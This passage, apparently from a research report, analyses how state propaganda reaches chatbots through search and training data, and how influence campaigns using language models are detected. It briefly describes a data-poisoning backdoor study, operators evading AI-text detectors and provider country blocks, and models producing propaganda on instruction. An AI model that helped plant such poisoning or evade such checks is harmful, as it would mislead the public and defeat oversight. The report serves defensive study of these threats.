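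|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez (NewsGuard), March 2025 | Ten AI tools | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% |
| Manchester and Bern, 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok | 13 questions, asked repeatedly | Answers that repeated a false claim; answers that referred to Pravda sites | 5%; 8% |
| ISD, 2025 | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok | Neutral, slanted and hostile questions in five languages | Answers that cited sources tied to the Russian state | 18% |
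| FDD, October–November 2025 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | About 180 neutral and slanted questions in English | Answers that cited state-aligned media from any country | 57% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI | 50 false claims in English, French and German | Answers that endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |

These rates can't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse, because each audit measured something different.

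The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. NewsGuard phrased each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Two-thirds of its prompts therefore pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood. This fairly tests whether a chatbot will help a propagandist, but it exaggerates how often an ordinary person would see the falsehood. In ISD's audit, about a tenth of answers to neutral questions cited Russian state sources, compared with about a quarter of answers to hostile ones.

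FDD also asked slanted questions, such as one about the situation in "liberated Mariupol". Many of the citations it found of Pravda and the Russian news agency TASS came from such questions. But the two outlets also appeared for 20 per cent of the neutral questions about Ukraine, or about four of the twenty. Claude cited Pravda when asked for the latest casualty figures, which may have been one of those four questions. FDD found no Pravda page among Google's first 100 results for the same question, possibly because Claude uses a different search engine, Brave. FDD ended every question with "Cite your sources", which probably produced more citations than people normally get.

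The definition of propaganda matters just as much. FDD's list ranges from Pravda to Singapore's Channel News Asia, and Al Jazeera was by far the most cited outlet on it. FDD reports that the chatbots directed users to Al Jazeera 52 per cent of the time, in 228 citations. About 180 questions to three chatbots should produce about 540 answers, and 52 per cent of those would be about 280, more than the number of citations. The figures are consistent only if FDD counted a question whenever any of the three chatbots cited Al Jazeera. The 52 per cent is therefore hard to compare with the 57 per cent of answers that cited any state-aligned outlet. Readers who regard Al Jazeera as a normal news organisation can't work out the rate without it from the published summary, though FDD has put its data online.

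Demos judged how the answers treated the false claims, which is closer to what matters. One claim was that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat products, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence for it. Just over half of all answers rejected or debunked the claims. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Adding these to the 16.6 per cent would nearly triple the apparent rate of propaganda, but omitting a warning is a much smaller failure than endorsing a false claim.

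The researchers at Manchester and Bern favoured data voids as the explanation because the chatbots referred to Pravda mostly in answers about narrow claims that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The chatbots also usually described the claims as disputed or unverified. The audit used only 13 questions, so a different set could easily change the percentages. The link between sparse coverage and references to Pravda is more convincing than the percentages because it fits how search works.

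However, data voids and deliberate manipulation can occur together, because a propagandist who invents a scandal creates a void and fills it at the same time. The finding is still evidence against the stronger claim that the network's huge output has changed what chatbots say about well-covered parts of the war.

None of these audits tested whether the propaganda sites caused the chatbots' answers to change. To test this, researchers would need to ask a model the same questions with and without those sites in its search results and compare the answers. Providers could easily run this test because they control the search results their models receive.

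### State media in training data

The best evidence on training comes from China, which wasn't at war. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of how government control of the media affects language models.

They began with CulturaX, an open collection of training text taken largely from Common Crawl. They searched its Chinese documents for long passages that also appeared in newspaper articles scripted by the government or in an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a provider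 that excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested indirectly whether it included the state material. They took 20-word phrases typical of that material and gave commercial models the first ten words of each. The models correctly completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data.

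In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2, a small open-weight model, extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model's output described China as a democratic country, whereas the original's had described it as an autocracy.

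This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training data and measured the result. It probably overstates the effect on a large commercial model, because Llama 2's earlier training included relatively little Chinese text and the new articles came at the end. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know how closely their experiment resembles the way companies train their models.

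They then looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose each about equally often. A similar difference appeared with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese websites.

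The last study covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Models tended to describe a government more favorably in its own language where the press was less free. The study included Ukraine and Israel but not Russia or Iran, presumably because too many Russian and Persian speakers live elsewhere. It is therefore of limited use for judging Russian or Iranian influence over accounts of their wars.

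Waight and colleagues think the influence they found was probably unintentional. It comes from decades of control over what newspapers print, which a government can't buy from a contractor in the middle of a war. They expect such influence to be strongest when the state produces a great deal of text, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language with little other material online. An English-language campaign about Gaza falls far short of the last condition, because English speakers have written so much else about the war.

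Drop Site News found material from Clock Tower X's sites in Common Crawl and conceded that it was "a drop in the bucket". It argued that this small amount might still be enough, citing an Anthropic study in which about 250 malicious documents planted a "backdoor" in models of every size tested. But the backdoor made a model produce gibberish when it met an unusual trigger phrase, and nothing else in the training data contradicted what the malicious documents taught about that phrase. Changing what a model says about Gaza would mean outweighing a vast amount of other text, and the study didn't test that.

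### The language of the question

A chatbot may give different answers about a war in different languages if text in those languages gives different accounts of it. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested this with recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini in 112 languages. The models rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. In one pair, the statements were that NATO's expansion bore substantial responsibility for the war and that Russia's expansionist policy did.

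Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a scale from -100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian). The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, with scores of about -70 in Ukrainian, -54 in Swedish, -45 in Russian and -43 in Mandarin. State control of Russia's media has evidently not made these models favour Russia, even in Russian.

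Countries whose languages produced answers less favourable to Ukraine tended to have a better opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). Among 41 donors, such countries also tended to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of -0.71).

Chupilkin suggests that information warfare could explain the pattern by filling the training data with each side's arguments. A simpler explanation is that people write what they think. If Indians are less hostile to Russia than Swedes are, Hindi text will reflect that whether or not Russia has run a campaign in Hindi. Poor model performance in a language could also have affected some scores. Sango, spoken in the Central African Republic, had the score closest to zero, -27. A model that handles Sango badly may rate opposite statements much the same, which would look like sympathy for Russia.

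Adapting a model for a particular country doesn't reliably give it that country's view of the war either. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four related open-weight models, some adapted for Ukrainian users and one for Russian users. Kamińska and Klynina asked the models about ten disputed subjects, including Crimea and the killings at Bucha, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. A Ukrainian-oriented model was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when questioned in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the mix of training text, the languages covered and the form of the question.

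### Tests of the Israeli websites

Journalists have asked chatbots questions and checked whether the answers cite the two sets of websites that Israel pays for, with conflicting results.

In April 2026 Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas, using language from one of Clock Tower X's sites. ChatGPT cited none of the network's sites. Brad Parscale's team said popular AI systems were using their material but declined to publish data. In July Drop Site News asked Perplexity, an AI search service, whether it was beneficial for the United States to enhance military cooperation with Israel. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia, one of the network's sites, as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the network.

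The results for Piro's Hanover Institute are just as mixed. Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* reports that the news site Politico got ChatGPT and Perplexity to cite Hanover's articles on Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. But Midlane (2026), in *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, attributes the successful tests to Piro itself, which sells this service and so has reason to advertise a success. Midlane's outlet, Novara Media, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity similar questions, and none used Hanover. The Jerusalem Post found that Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover when asked "Is the IDF the most moral army?"

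The wording of the questions could explain some of this. Hanover has an article called "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?", which is almost identical to the question the Jerusalem Post asked. A question worded differently would bring in more competing pages. But wording can't explain all of it, since Axios used a site's own language and still got no citation.

The choice of product probably matters more. Perplexity is built around searching the web, while ChatGPT can answer some questions without a search. According to FDD, Claude uses Brave's search engine, Gemini uses Google's index, and ChatGPT has used both Bing and Google. A page that ranks well in one search engine may not appear in another. All the reported citations of Clock Tower X's sites came from Perplexity and Copilot, and the Jerusalem Post's result came from Perplexity. But Perplexity also ignored Hanover in Novara's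 test, so the choice of product alone doesn't explain the results.

Timing may also have made a difference. By July, search engines had had three more months since Axios's test to find the Clock Tower X sites. Hanover's articles were only days old at the time of the first tests. Novara published its results on 21 August, after Politico had exposed the institute. By then, a search might have returned news stories about Hanover alongside its own articles, or a provider might have ranked the site lower, though no provider has said that it did.

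Chance is the simplest explanation. Kamińska and Klynina cite an earlier audit of commercial chatbots in which the same question about Russian disinformation sometimes produced accurate answers and sometimes false ones. One citation is enough to prove that a chatbot can use a site, but a single failure proves very little. Measuring how often it happens would require repeating questions dozens of times on each product, with the wording fixed in advance.

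The tests are even weaker evidence that Israel changed the content of the answers. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without Allyvia, since many American politicians and think tanks favour military cooperation with Israel. The question was also leading, because it asked whether cooperation was "beneficial". A better test would use several wordings of the question and repeat them with Allyvia removed from the search results.

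Drop Site also tested whether chatbots would reveal who was behind a site by asking five of them for the latest news from Paxpoint, another site in the network. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the material came from Israel. Perplexity and Copilot did not, though their users most needed the warning because both products had cited the network's sites. Because the question named Paxpoint, the result doesn't show whether Claude or ChatGPT would give the same warning when the site was one of several sources for an ordinary answer.

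### What is known about users' beliefs

None of these studies measured whether anyone changed their mind about a war after reading a chatbot's answer. The audits and the journalists' tests examined answers that only the testers saw.

Enough people get news from chatbots for the question to matter. Chupilkin cites a 2026 Reuters Institute survey in which 10 per cent of people said they had used AI chatbots for news in the previous week. But in the experiments where a chatbot changed people's opinions, researchers had told it to argue for one side, whereas a chatbot that cites Allyvia or Pravda usually draws on several other sources too.

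Waight and colleagues are concerned that people accept claims from a chatbot that they would doubt in a state newspaper, because the chatbot hides where the claims came from. An experiment could test this by giving one group an answer based partly on state media, a second group the same answer with the source named, and a third group an answer based on independent reporting. Comparing the three groups' opinions would separate the effect of the propaganda from the effect of hiding its source.

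### What providers have done

The providers' public responses have been mostly general. OpenAI told Euronews it had teams working against low-credibility sources and suspected covert operations, Nilsson-Julien reported. Mistral said it kept investing in detection and prevention. A source familiar with Anthropic mentioned its threat intelligence team and said Claude was meant to present a range of perspectives, especially when a source might have an agenda. Google and xAI had not replied before the article was published. None of the responses included figures for how often the companies' chatbots cite state propaganda.

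OpenAI also objected that Demos had tested a retired model, available only through the interface for software developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral made a similar distinction between its raw models and its finished product. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that ordinary users get better answers. When FDD repeated its questions through the developers' interfaces, the models cited Pravda only about a fifth as often as in the chat versions. They cited Al Jazeera on 45 per cent of the Gaza questions, down from 70 per cent. FDD couldn't explain the gap, and it tested different models from Demos, but its result suggests that audits through these interfaces can understate the problem.

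The state media labels that FDD recommends would work better for live search than for training. A provider can label a link to TASS, but it can't easily label a phrase that its model learned from one of thousands of copies. Waight and colleagues add that companies could remove the differences between answers in different languages, for example by translating every question into English first. That would hide the effect they measured but leave state media in the training data.

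Providers can't safely leave the labelling to the models either. FDD gave Claude the list of outlets from its study and asked which were state-aligned. Claude missed Press TV, which the Iranian state owns, and added Cuba's state news agency, which wasn't on the list.

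## How campaigns are detected and how many are missed

Almost everything the public knows about covert use of language models comes from detected campaigns. Model providers can read the prompts and study the accounts behind them. Social media platforms can see who logs in and which accounts are linked. Outside researchers mostly have to work from the wording and timing of published posts.

### What providers can see

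A provider's investigators usually start with an account. They read its prompts, note the language and hours of use, and search the web for text that the model produced, because an exact match ties the account to a published post. Prompts can also contradict an operator's cover story. In February 2026 OpenAI described users who drafted emails to American officials on behalf of a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China, not the traditional ones typical of Hong Kong, and mostly kept mainland office hours.

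Users also reveal work they did elsewhere. In a status report on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement mentioned a hashtag that roughly means "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found it on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, on accounts whose creation dates clustered around late October 2025. One X account using the hashtag had previously posted only nine replies, all in January, attacking a Chinese dissident and a human rights group, which connected two campaigns. None of the posts seemed to come from OpenAI's models, so a search for text generated by those models would have missed them.

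This kind of investigation misses operators who don't use the provider's model or don't reveal enough to stand out. Someone who asks for a translation or a logo looks like any other customer, so OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging prompts one at a time. VPNs, which disguise a user's location, weaken the evidence about where an operator is. OpenAI found that the Burke Institute's promoters used them, and according to Iran Journal, so did the people behind Bogus Bylines.

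Similarities between campaigns can also mislead. In October 2025 OpenAI exposed a probably Chinese operation whose accounts somewhat resembled those of Spamouflage, a much older Chinese operation. OpenAI found no technical link between the two and gave the new one a separate name.

### What platforms can see

Platforms hold the best evidence that accounts belong to the same operation, because they can check which ones log in from the same device, share a phone number or pay for advertisements with the same card. They publish little of this, but Facebook shows where some pages' managers are. In the campaign for Konstantin Rudnev, the alleged cult leader, OpenAI noticed that a page called El Horizonte listed an editorial address in Argentina, while its managers were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. The operation had registered all six of its supposed news pages within two days.

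A platform that has mapped a network can remove it all at once. Dark Reading reported that Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and one group in its action against Stoic.

Each platform has data on only its own part of a campaign, which may also run on several others. A login doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote a post, or which government, if any, paid for it. Operators can also buy old accounts from unrelated suppliers, which gives a new network a misleading history.

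Operators can use a platform's enforcement against their targets. The Chinese user's reports described provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. They also quoted an official who said that operators had forged documents from an American county court to get a platform to take something down, but had not completed the attempt. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints. If the reports are accurate, some accounts that platforms restrict for abuse belong to a campaign's victims.

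The evidence for a campaign is stronger when observers combine what they know. Microsoft had reported some of Storm-2035's websites before OpenAI found the ChatGPT accounts used to write for them. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta confirmed that an Instagram account that posted the operation's comments was connected to Iran.

### What outside researchers can see

Without login records, researchers look for accounts that are suspiciously similar. Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University identified the first 37 PRISONBREAK accounts because they shared several habits, including a long silence before January 2025, the same posting hours and identical strings of hashtags. Each habit is common, but few unrelated accounts would share all of them.

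Fittarelli and colleagues also found that about half the accounts had registered with email addresses from the same domain. They could see only part of the domain name, but it didn't match any of the popular email services they considered. Of 83 accounts that had reposted an item from another account, TelAviv_Tehran, 70 looked like accounts that sell engagement, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts. From this and other overlaps, such as shared videos, they concluded with medium confidence that TelAviv_Tehran and the network were coordinating. The overlap among sellers is weaker evidence than it looks, because unconnected customers can buy from the same seller.

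To judge who ran the network, the researchers listed ten pieces of evidence and asked whether each fitted the Israeli government, the American government or some other government. Consistent use of Persian and professional use of AI tools fitted all three, so neither helped distinguish them. Apparent advance knowledge of the Evin Prison strike helped much more. The list lets readers check the reasoning, but it makes the case look broader than it is. For example, advance knowledge of strikes and posts synchronised with strikes are separate entries, although they are largely the same clue.

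Language models should weaken repeated wording as a traditional clue to a campaign, but it is harder to say how much they have done so. Cho and Yoon found far less shared wording in election posts from 2024 than in Russian trolls' posts from 2016. They also found that 91 per cent of the 2016 posts appeared in the same second as at least one other post, compared with 8.3 per cent of the 2024 posts.

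Both comparisons have a serious flaw. Reposts made up 40 per cent of the 2016 posts but only 0.01 per cent of the 2024 ones. That is implausibly low for ordinary X users and suggests that whoever collected the later posts left reposts out, which by itself would remove much of the repeated wording. For the timing test, Cho and Yoon drew 1,063 posts at random from nearly 133,000. If two accounts had posted together and one of the posts was in the sample, the other had less than a 1 per cent chance of being in it, so the sampling would have hidden most coordination.

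### Tracing CopyCop's articles to a model

The most detailed attempt to infer from published propaganda which model produced it concerns CopyCop, the Russian network of imitation news sites. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles that 84 of these sites had published between December 2024 and December 2025. They relied on the French agency VIGINUM and on Recorded Future to identify the network, so the study doesn't test who ran it. Sites were disappearing as the network continued to be exposed, and the collection contains only articles that were still online.

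For comparison, the researchers used 2,385 articles on similar subjects from 12 sources in the Ouest-France newspaper group. The Russian campaign had impersonated Ouest-France, and four of the study's 15 authors work for the group.

They first compared the style of CopyCop's articles with that of newspaper articles. One program scored objectivity from 0 to 1 by counting vague and subjective words and weighing them against factual details such as names, dates and figures. CopyCop's articles averaged 0.55 and the newspapers' 0.74. On average, 11 per cent of the sentences in a CopyCop article contained quotations, compared with 32 per cent in a newspaper article. CopyCop's articles were also more negative, especially towards the end. These features help to identify propaganda, but they don't show that a machine wrote it, because a human propagandist's articles would probably share them.

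The evidence that a model wrote the text comes mainly from leftover instructions. The researchers had another language model, a version of Qwen, read each article and look for them. It flagged 238 articles, or 9 per cent of the collection, on 50 of the 84 sites:

- 115 contained comments on the writing task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron.
- 81, mainly on one website, adopted an invented identity, typically an expert with more than 30 years of experience.
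- 42 contained stray English, sometimes mixed with French, as in "But may be que".

The most revealing leftover model output is a ten-point checklist at the top of an article about Jeffrey Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell. The model wrote that it had rewritten the source in French, removed references to other media, condemned Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, and written positively about Putin, but could not follow an instruction about France's economic problems because the source didn't discuss them. Outsiders rarely get this close to seeing an operator's prompt. The checklist could also explain some of the differences in style, since a model that has to leave out other media will quote fewer people, though it comes from a single article.

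Icard and colleagues describe the totals as approximate because they did not check Qwen's output against articles that people had labelled. Some of the stray English may not have come from a language model. One of their examples is an invitation to subscribe and receive the latest posts by email, which blogging software often adds automatically.

The articles also repeated each other. Nearly 10 per cent shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5 per cent of the newspaper articles. This repetition is consistent with automated production, but people copying and pasting could also have produced it.

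To find out which model the operators had used, the researchers turned to a method called RAIDAR. It assumes that a language model changes a text less when a model wrote it in the first place. They asked seven open-weight models to rewrite every article seven times, with slightly different requests such as "Polish this text in French". They then scored how much of each article survived:

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

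If Llama 3 wrote CopyCop's articles, it should change them less when rewriting them than it changes newspaper articles. Each rewrite gets a score for its similarity to the original. A score of 1 means the model changed nothing. If turning a 1,000-character article into a rewrite of the same length takes 300 edits, the score is 0.7.

Three of the seven models were the versions of Llama 3 that Recorded Future had named as the most likely candidates. All three gave the predicted result, changing CopyCop's articles less than the newspapers'. Mistral and Zephyr, a model built on Mistral, did too, although nobody had suspected either, and Mistral showed the largest gap of all. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Google's Gemma gave the opposite result.

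Icard and colleagues conclude that the test supports the attribution to Llama 3 and that Mistral's models may also have been used. The test is weak evidence for any one family, though. The two sets of articles differ in style and sourcing as well as authorship, and a model may make fewer changes to a string of generalities than to a detailed news report. A better test would include articles that each candidate had written from the same kind of instructions, to show what a correct match looks like. The method also can't identify a model that isn't among the candidates. Testing each candidate took 95.5 hours on average on a specialised processor, which discourages a wider search.

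Language models very likely wrote articles for most of these sites, since more than half the sites published leftover instructions. Llama 3 was plausibly one of the models, but the evidence for this comes mainly from separate work by Recorded Future and includes statements by the man it believes runs the network. The study doesn't prove whether a language model wrote any particular article that has no leftover instructions.

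### Classifiers and false alarms

Most social media posts contain no leftover instructions, so investigators sometimes use classifiers, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. Some classifiers learn from examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable each word is, because language models tend to produce likely words. A third kind makes small changes to a text and checks whether the text becomes less probable, which usually happens when a model wrote the original. Providers can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's wording, but an operator running an open-weight model has no reason to include one.

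Even an accurate classifier gives many false alarms when people wrote most of the posts. Suppose that 10,000 posts about a war include 200 written by a model. A tool catches 90 per cent of those 200 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,800. It produces 180 correct flags and 98 false alarms, so about 35 per cent of its flags are wrong, and it misses 20 model-written posts. The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how common model-written posts are, even if the tool stays the same:

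| Model-written posts among 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | About 100 | 85% |
| 200 | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |

Even when the tool correctly flags a post as model-written, that doesn't show the post is propaganda, because many people use language models to translate or tidy up their own opinions. If only 20 of the 200 model-written posts belonged to a campaign, the tool would probably flag 18 of them, and more than nine in ten of its 278 flags would be on posts from outside the campaign.

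Investigators can reduce false accusations by judging accounts instead of single posts. If the detection tool's mistakes were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging at least five of a person's ten posts would be about 1 in 40 million. The real chance is higher because the mistakes are not independent. If the tool misclassifies one post because its author writes formal or second-language English, it will probably misclassify others for the same reason, and could flag the same innocent person repeatedly.

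Short posts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. If a tool averages a score over the words in a text, chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of words, so the score for a 25-word post is about four times as noisy as the score for a 400-word article.

Operators can easily remove some of the patterns that detection tools rely on by changing a few words or deleting the dashes. Translation can cause a tool to miss generated text, because the translator's wording replaces the model's. It can also cause a tool to flag a sincere opinion written in Persian, because a machine chose the English words. Icard and colleagues add that classifiers trained on examples work poorly on languages and models that weren't in their training data.

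People can't reliably detect machine writing either. Olejnik cites an experiment on election disinformation in which participants could tell it from human writing only 42 per cent of the time.

In 2024 Naushad UzZaman, a co-founder of Blackbird.AI, told Dark Reading that detectors of AI-written text flagged too much human writing and would probably never become reliable, because developers could use any good detector to train a better generator. His warning seems fair for short comments on a war, but it may be too pessimistic for long, unedited articles such as the three from the Hanover Institute that 404 Media tested, whose odd prose was a separate reason for suspicion.

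### How long exposure takes

Comparing the first known activity with the date of public exposure gives a rough idea of how long campaigns go unnoticed.

| Campaign | First known activity | Public exposure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against Takaichi | Late October 2025 | February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Stoic | After 7 October 2023 | May 2024 | Under 8 months |
| PRISONBREAK | January 2025 | October 2025 | About 8 months |
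| Stop News, after its first exposure | By January 2025 | October 2025 | At least 8 months |
| Burke Institute | February or September 2025 | August 2026 | 18 or 11 months |
| Bogus Bylines | July 2025 | October 2026 | About 15 months |

The campaigns' starting dates are uncertain. The Burke Institute's operators registered its website in February 2025, but the articles OpenAI sampled dated from September onwards. PRISONBREAK's operators created nearly all its accounts in 2023, and dating the campaign from then would add more than a year to the delay before detection.

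The end dates have a different problem, because investigators usually act before they publish. Meta had stopped a related campaign in March 2026, and OpenAI had banned the Bogus Bylines accounts by August. Outlets were still publishing the operation's articles in October, so exposing one part of a campaign may not warn editors dealing with another part.

Within minutes of the bombing of Evin Prison, the PRISONBREAK campaign urged people in Tehran to go there, but it was not exposed until more than three months after the ceasefire. By then, BBC Persian had already flagged the prison video as fabricated. Fact-checkers can reject a single false item without knowing who made it, which may be more useful to readers during a war than a careful attribution later.

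Disclosure makes campaigns much faster to expose. Politico and 404 Media both reported on the Hanover Institute within a month of its launch, helped by a notice on its website and by public filings that named the contractor.

The table probably understates the usual delay, because it leaves out campaigns that nobody has exposed yet. A campaign that began in 2024 and has not been exposed has already stayed hidden longer than any in the table.

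### Exposed campaigns and all campaigns

The number of exposed campaigns depends partly on how investigators count them. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but these included hackers and fraudsters as well as influence operations. CopyCop goes by more than one name, and Storm-2035 turned out to have the same operator as a campaign that investigators had treated as separate. Meta removed more than 500 accounts in its action against Stoic, but these made up a single campaign.

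Comparing two lists of detected campaigns can help estimate how many were missed, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two catches. Suppose a provider finds 20 campaigns, a platform finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The provider has found two-thirds of the platform's campaigns. If it has also found two-thirds of all campaigns, there are 30 in total, and five are on neither list.

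The calculation works only if the two searches are independent, and they aren't. OpenAI began investigating No Bell because of a lead from Meta, and it shares its own findings with other companies. Shared leads put more campaigns on both lists, which makes the estimate of the total too low. Both companies may also be unable to find a campaign that runs a private model and works through small messaging groups.

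Investigators sometimes find the same network independently. Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, found part of a probably Chinese network on X after OpenAI had banned the network's ChatGPT accounts. The X accounts were still active. A few such overlaps suggest that investigators are searching some of the same places, but there are too few to estimate how many campaigns are missed.

The campaigns that investigators miss probably differ from the ones they find. Investigators catch operators who leave instructions to the model in their articles, reuse profile pictures or describe their work to ChatGPT. They also find campaigns more easily in languages they read and on platforms that share data. The exposed campaigns are therefore good evidence of what some operators do, but a poor basis for estimating the total amount of state activity.

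### Who is looking

The ability to detect campaigns has grown in some places and shrunk in others. AI providers did little of this work before 2024, but their threat reports have since become a main source of evidence about what operators ask language models to do.

Fittarelli and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that many platforms had recently cut or eliminated the teams that remove coordinated fake accounts. Meta was still acting in 2026, when it removed Facebook pages linked to No Bell, an Iranian network of 294 Instagram accounts, and activity connected with the Burke Institute. X had suspended many of the accounts in the operation that Philstar.com noticed, but it had not answered the Citizen Lab about PRISONBREAK when the findings were published.

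Takedown totals alone can't show whether platforms have become better or worse at detecting campaigns. A fall may mean there are fewer campaigns or fewer people looking for them.

Limited access to data has become a serious obstacle for outside researchers. The Citizen Lab's large-scale analysis of PRISONBREAK relied on Clemson's access to X through an authorised third party. Fittarelli and colleagues say that they could not confirm who ran the network because they lacked account data, and that platforms' restrictions now make attribution especially difficult.

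Access has improved in one respect, because researchers who studied pro-Iranian networks on X in 2026 could use location data about the accounts. A VPN can make the data misleading, but they still give researchers a reason to look more closely at an account that claims to be Scottish and connects through an Iranian app.

In the United States, the State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024, under President Biden, after Congress did not renew its authority. The Trump administration closed its successor, the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office, in April 2025, and has also closed the FBI's foreign influence task force. These closures may hurt attribution more than detection, because companies and universities can find fake accounts but rarely have the legal powers or intelligence sources to identify the office that paid for them. The evidence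 linking CopyCop to Russian military intelligence, for example, comes partly from the US Treasury. OpenAI interpreted its Chinese user's reports with the help of a 2023 case in which the Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents abroad.

France still has a public agency, VIGINUM, that detects influence campaigns. The agency's research on Stop News led OpenAI to lower its estimate of that operation's reach, and Icard and colleagues drew part of their evidence from VIGINUM's report on CopyCop's sites. But the agency concentrates on threats to France and can't replace the American agencies that dealt with campaigns aimed at Americans.

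## Whether AI companies' rules have constrained states

An AI provider that finds a propagandist among its customers can close the account. It can also act earlier by blocking whole countries or training its model to refuse certain requests. These measures work only on people who use that provider's models.

### What the rules forbid

Providers revise their rules often, so each version in the table has a date.

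| Provider | Rules | Deceptive campaigns | Political persuasion | Hiding the use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policies, October 2025 | Bans deceit, impersonation and election interference | Bans political campaigning and lobbying | Separate terms of use forbid passing output off as human work |
| Anthropic | Usage policy, September 2025 | Bans coordinated fake accounts and other deception | Allows political writing but bans deceptive campaigns and voter targeting | Chatbots that serve the public must say they are AI |
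| Google | Generative AI prohibited use policy, December 2024 | Bans misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes | No general ban | Bans claiming that a person alone made the content, if the aim is to deceive |
| Meta | Llama 4 acceptable use policy, April 2025 | Bans disinformation and fake online engagement | No general ban | Bans presenting output as human-generated |
| DeepSeek | Licence for the R1 model, January 2025 | No limits | No limits | No limits |
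| Alibaba | Licence for the Qwen3 models, April 2025 | No limits | No limits | No limits |

OpenAI's written rules are the broadest, because they ban campaigning and lobbying even by people who say openly whom they work for. Anthropic had a similar ban but narrowed it in September 2025, after users complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and ordinary political writing.

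The two Chinese companies released these models under the standard MIT and Apache 2.0 software licences, which don't restrict what people use the software for. Their own chatbots have terms of service, and since September 2025 Chinese regulations have required online services to label AI-generated text, but neither affects someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine. Meta's licence forbids disinformation, so CopyCop's operators probably broke it, but they very likely ran altered versions of Llama 3 on their own servers, where nobody could enforce it.

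### Country blocks

OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies with majority owners in unsupported countries such as China, wherever the companies operate.

Propagandists from all three countries have gained access anyway. The Russians who promoted the Burke Institute used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, and so did two groups of Chinese users that OpenAI banned in June 2026. The most serious wartime case is Iran's. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had removed three accounts whose users worked in or for named state propaganda bodies. One of these bodies was the part of the culture ministry that runs Iran's cultural attachés abroad. Another operated what it called a cognitive warfare command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The users had registered with VPNs and foreign phone numbers.

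The officials used Claude extensively before Anthropic stopped them. Besides the doctrine and funeral plans, Claude turned official intelligence bulletins into propaganda in six languages. One campaign about the 2026 war attributed false claims to American research institutes, including Brookings and RAND. Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guard Corps spread some of the operation's output on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging platform. Anthropic put the operation in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale. The block didn't keep the officials out. They revealed themselves by repeatedly telling Claude where they were, what they did and which institution employed them.

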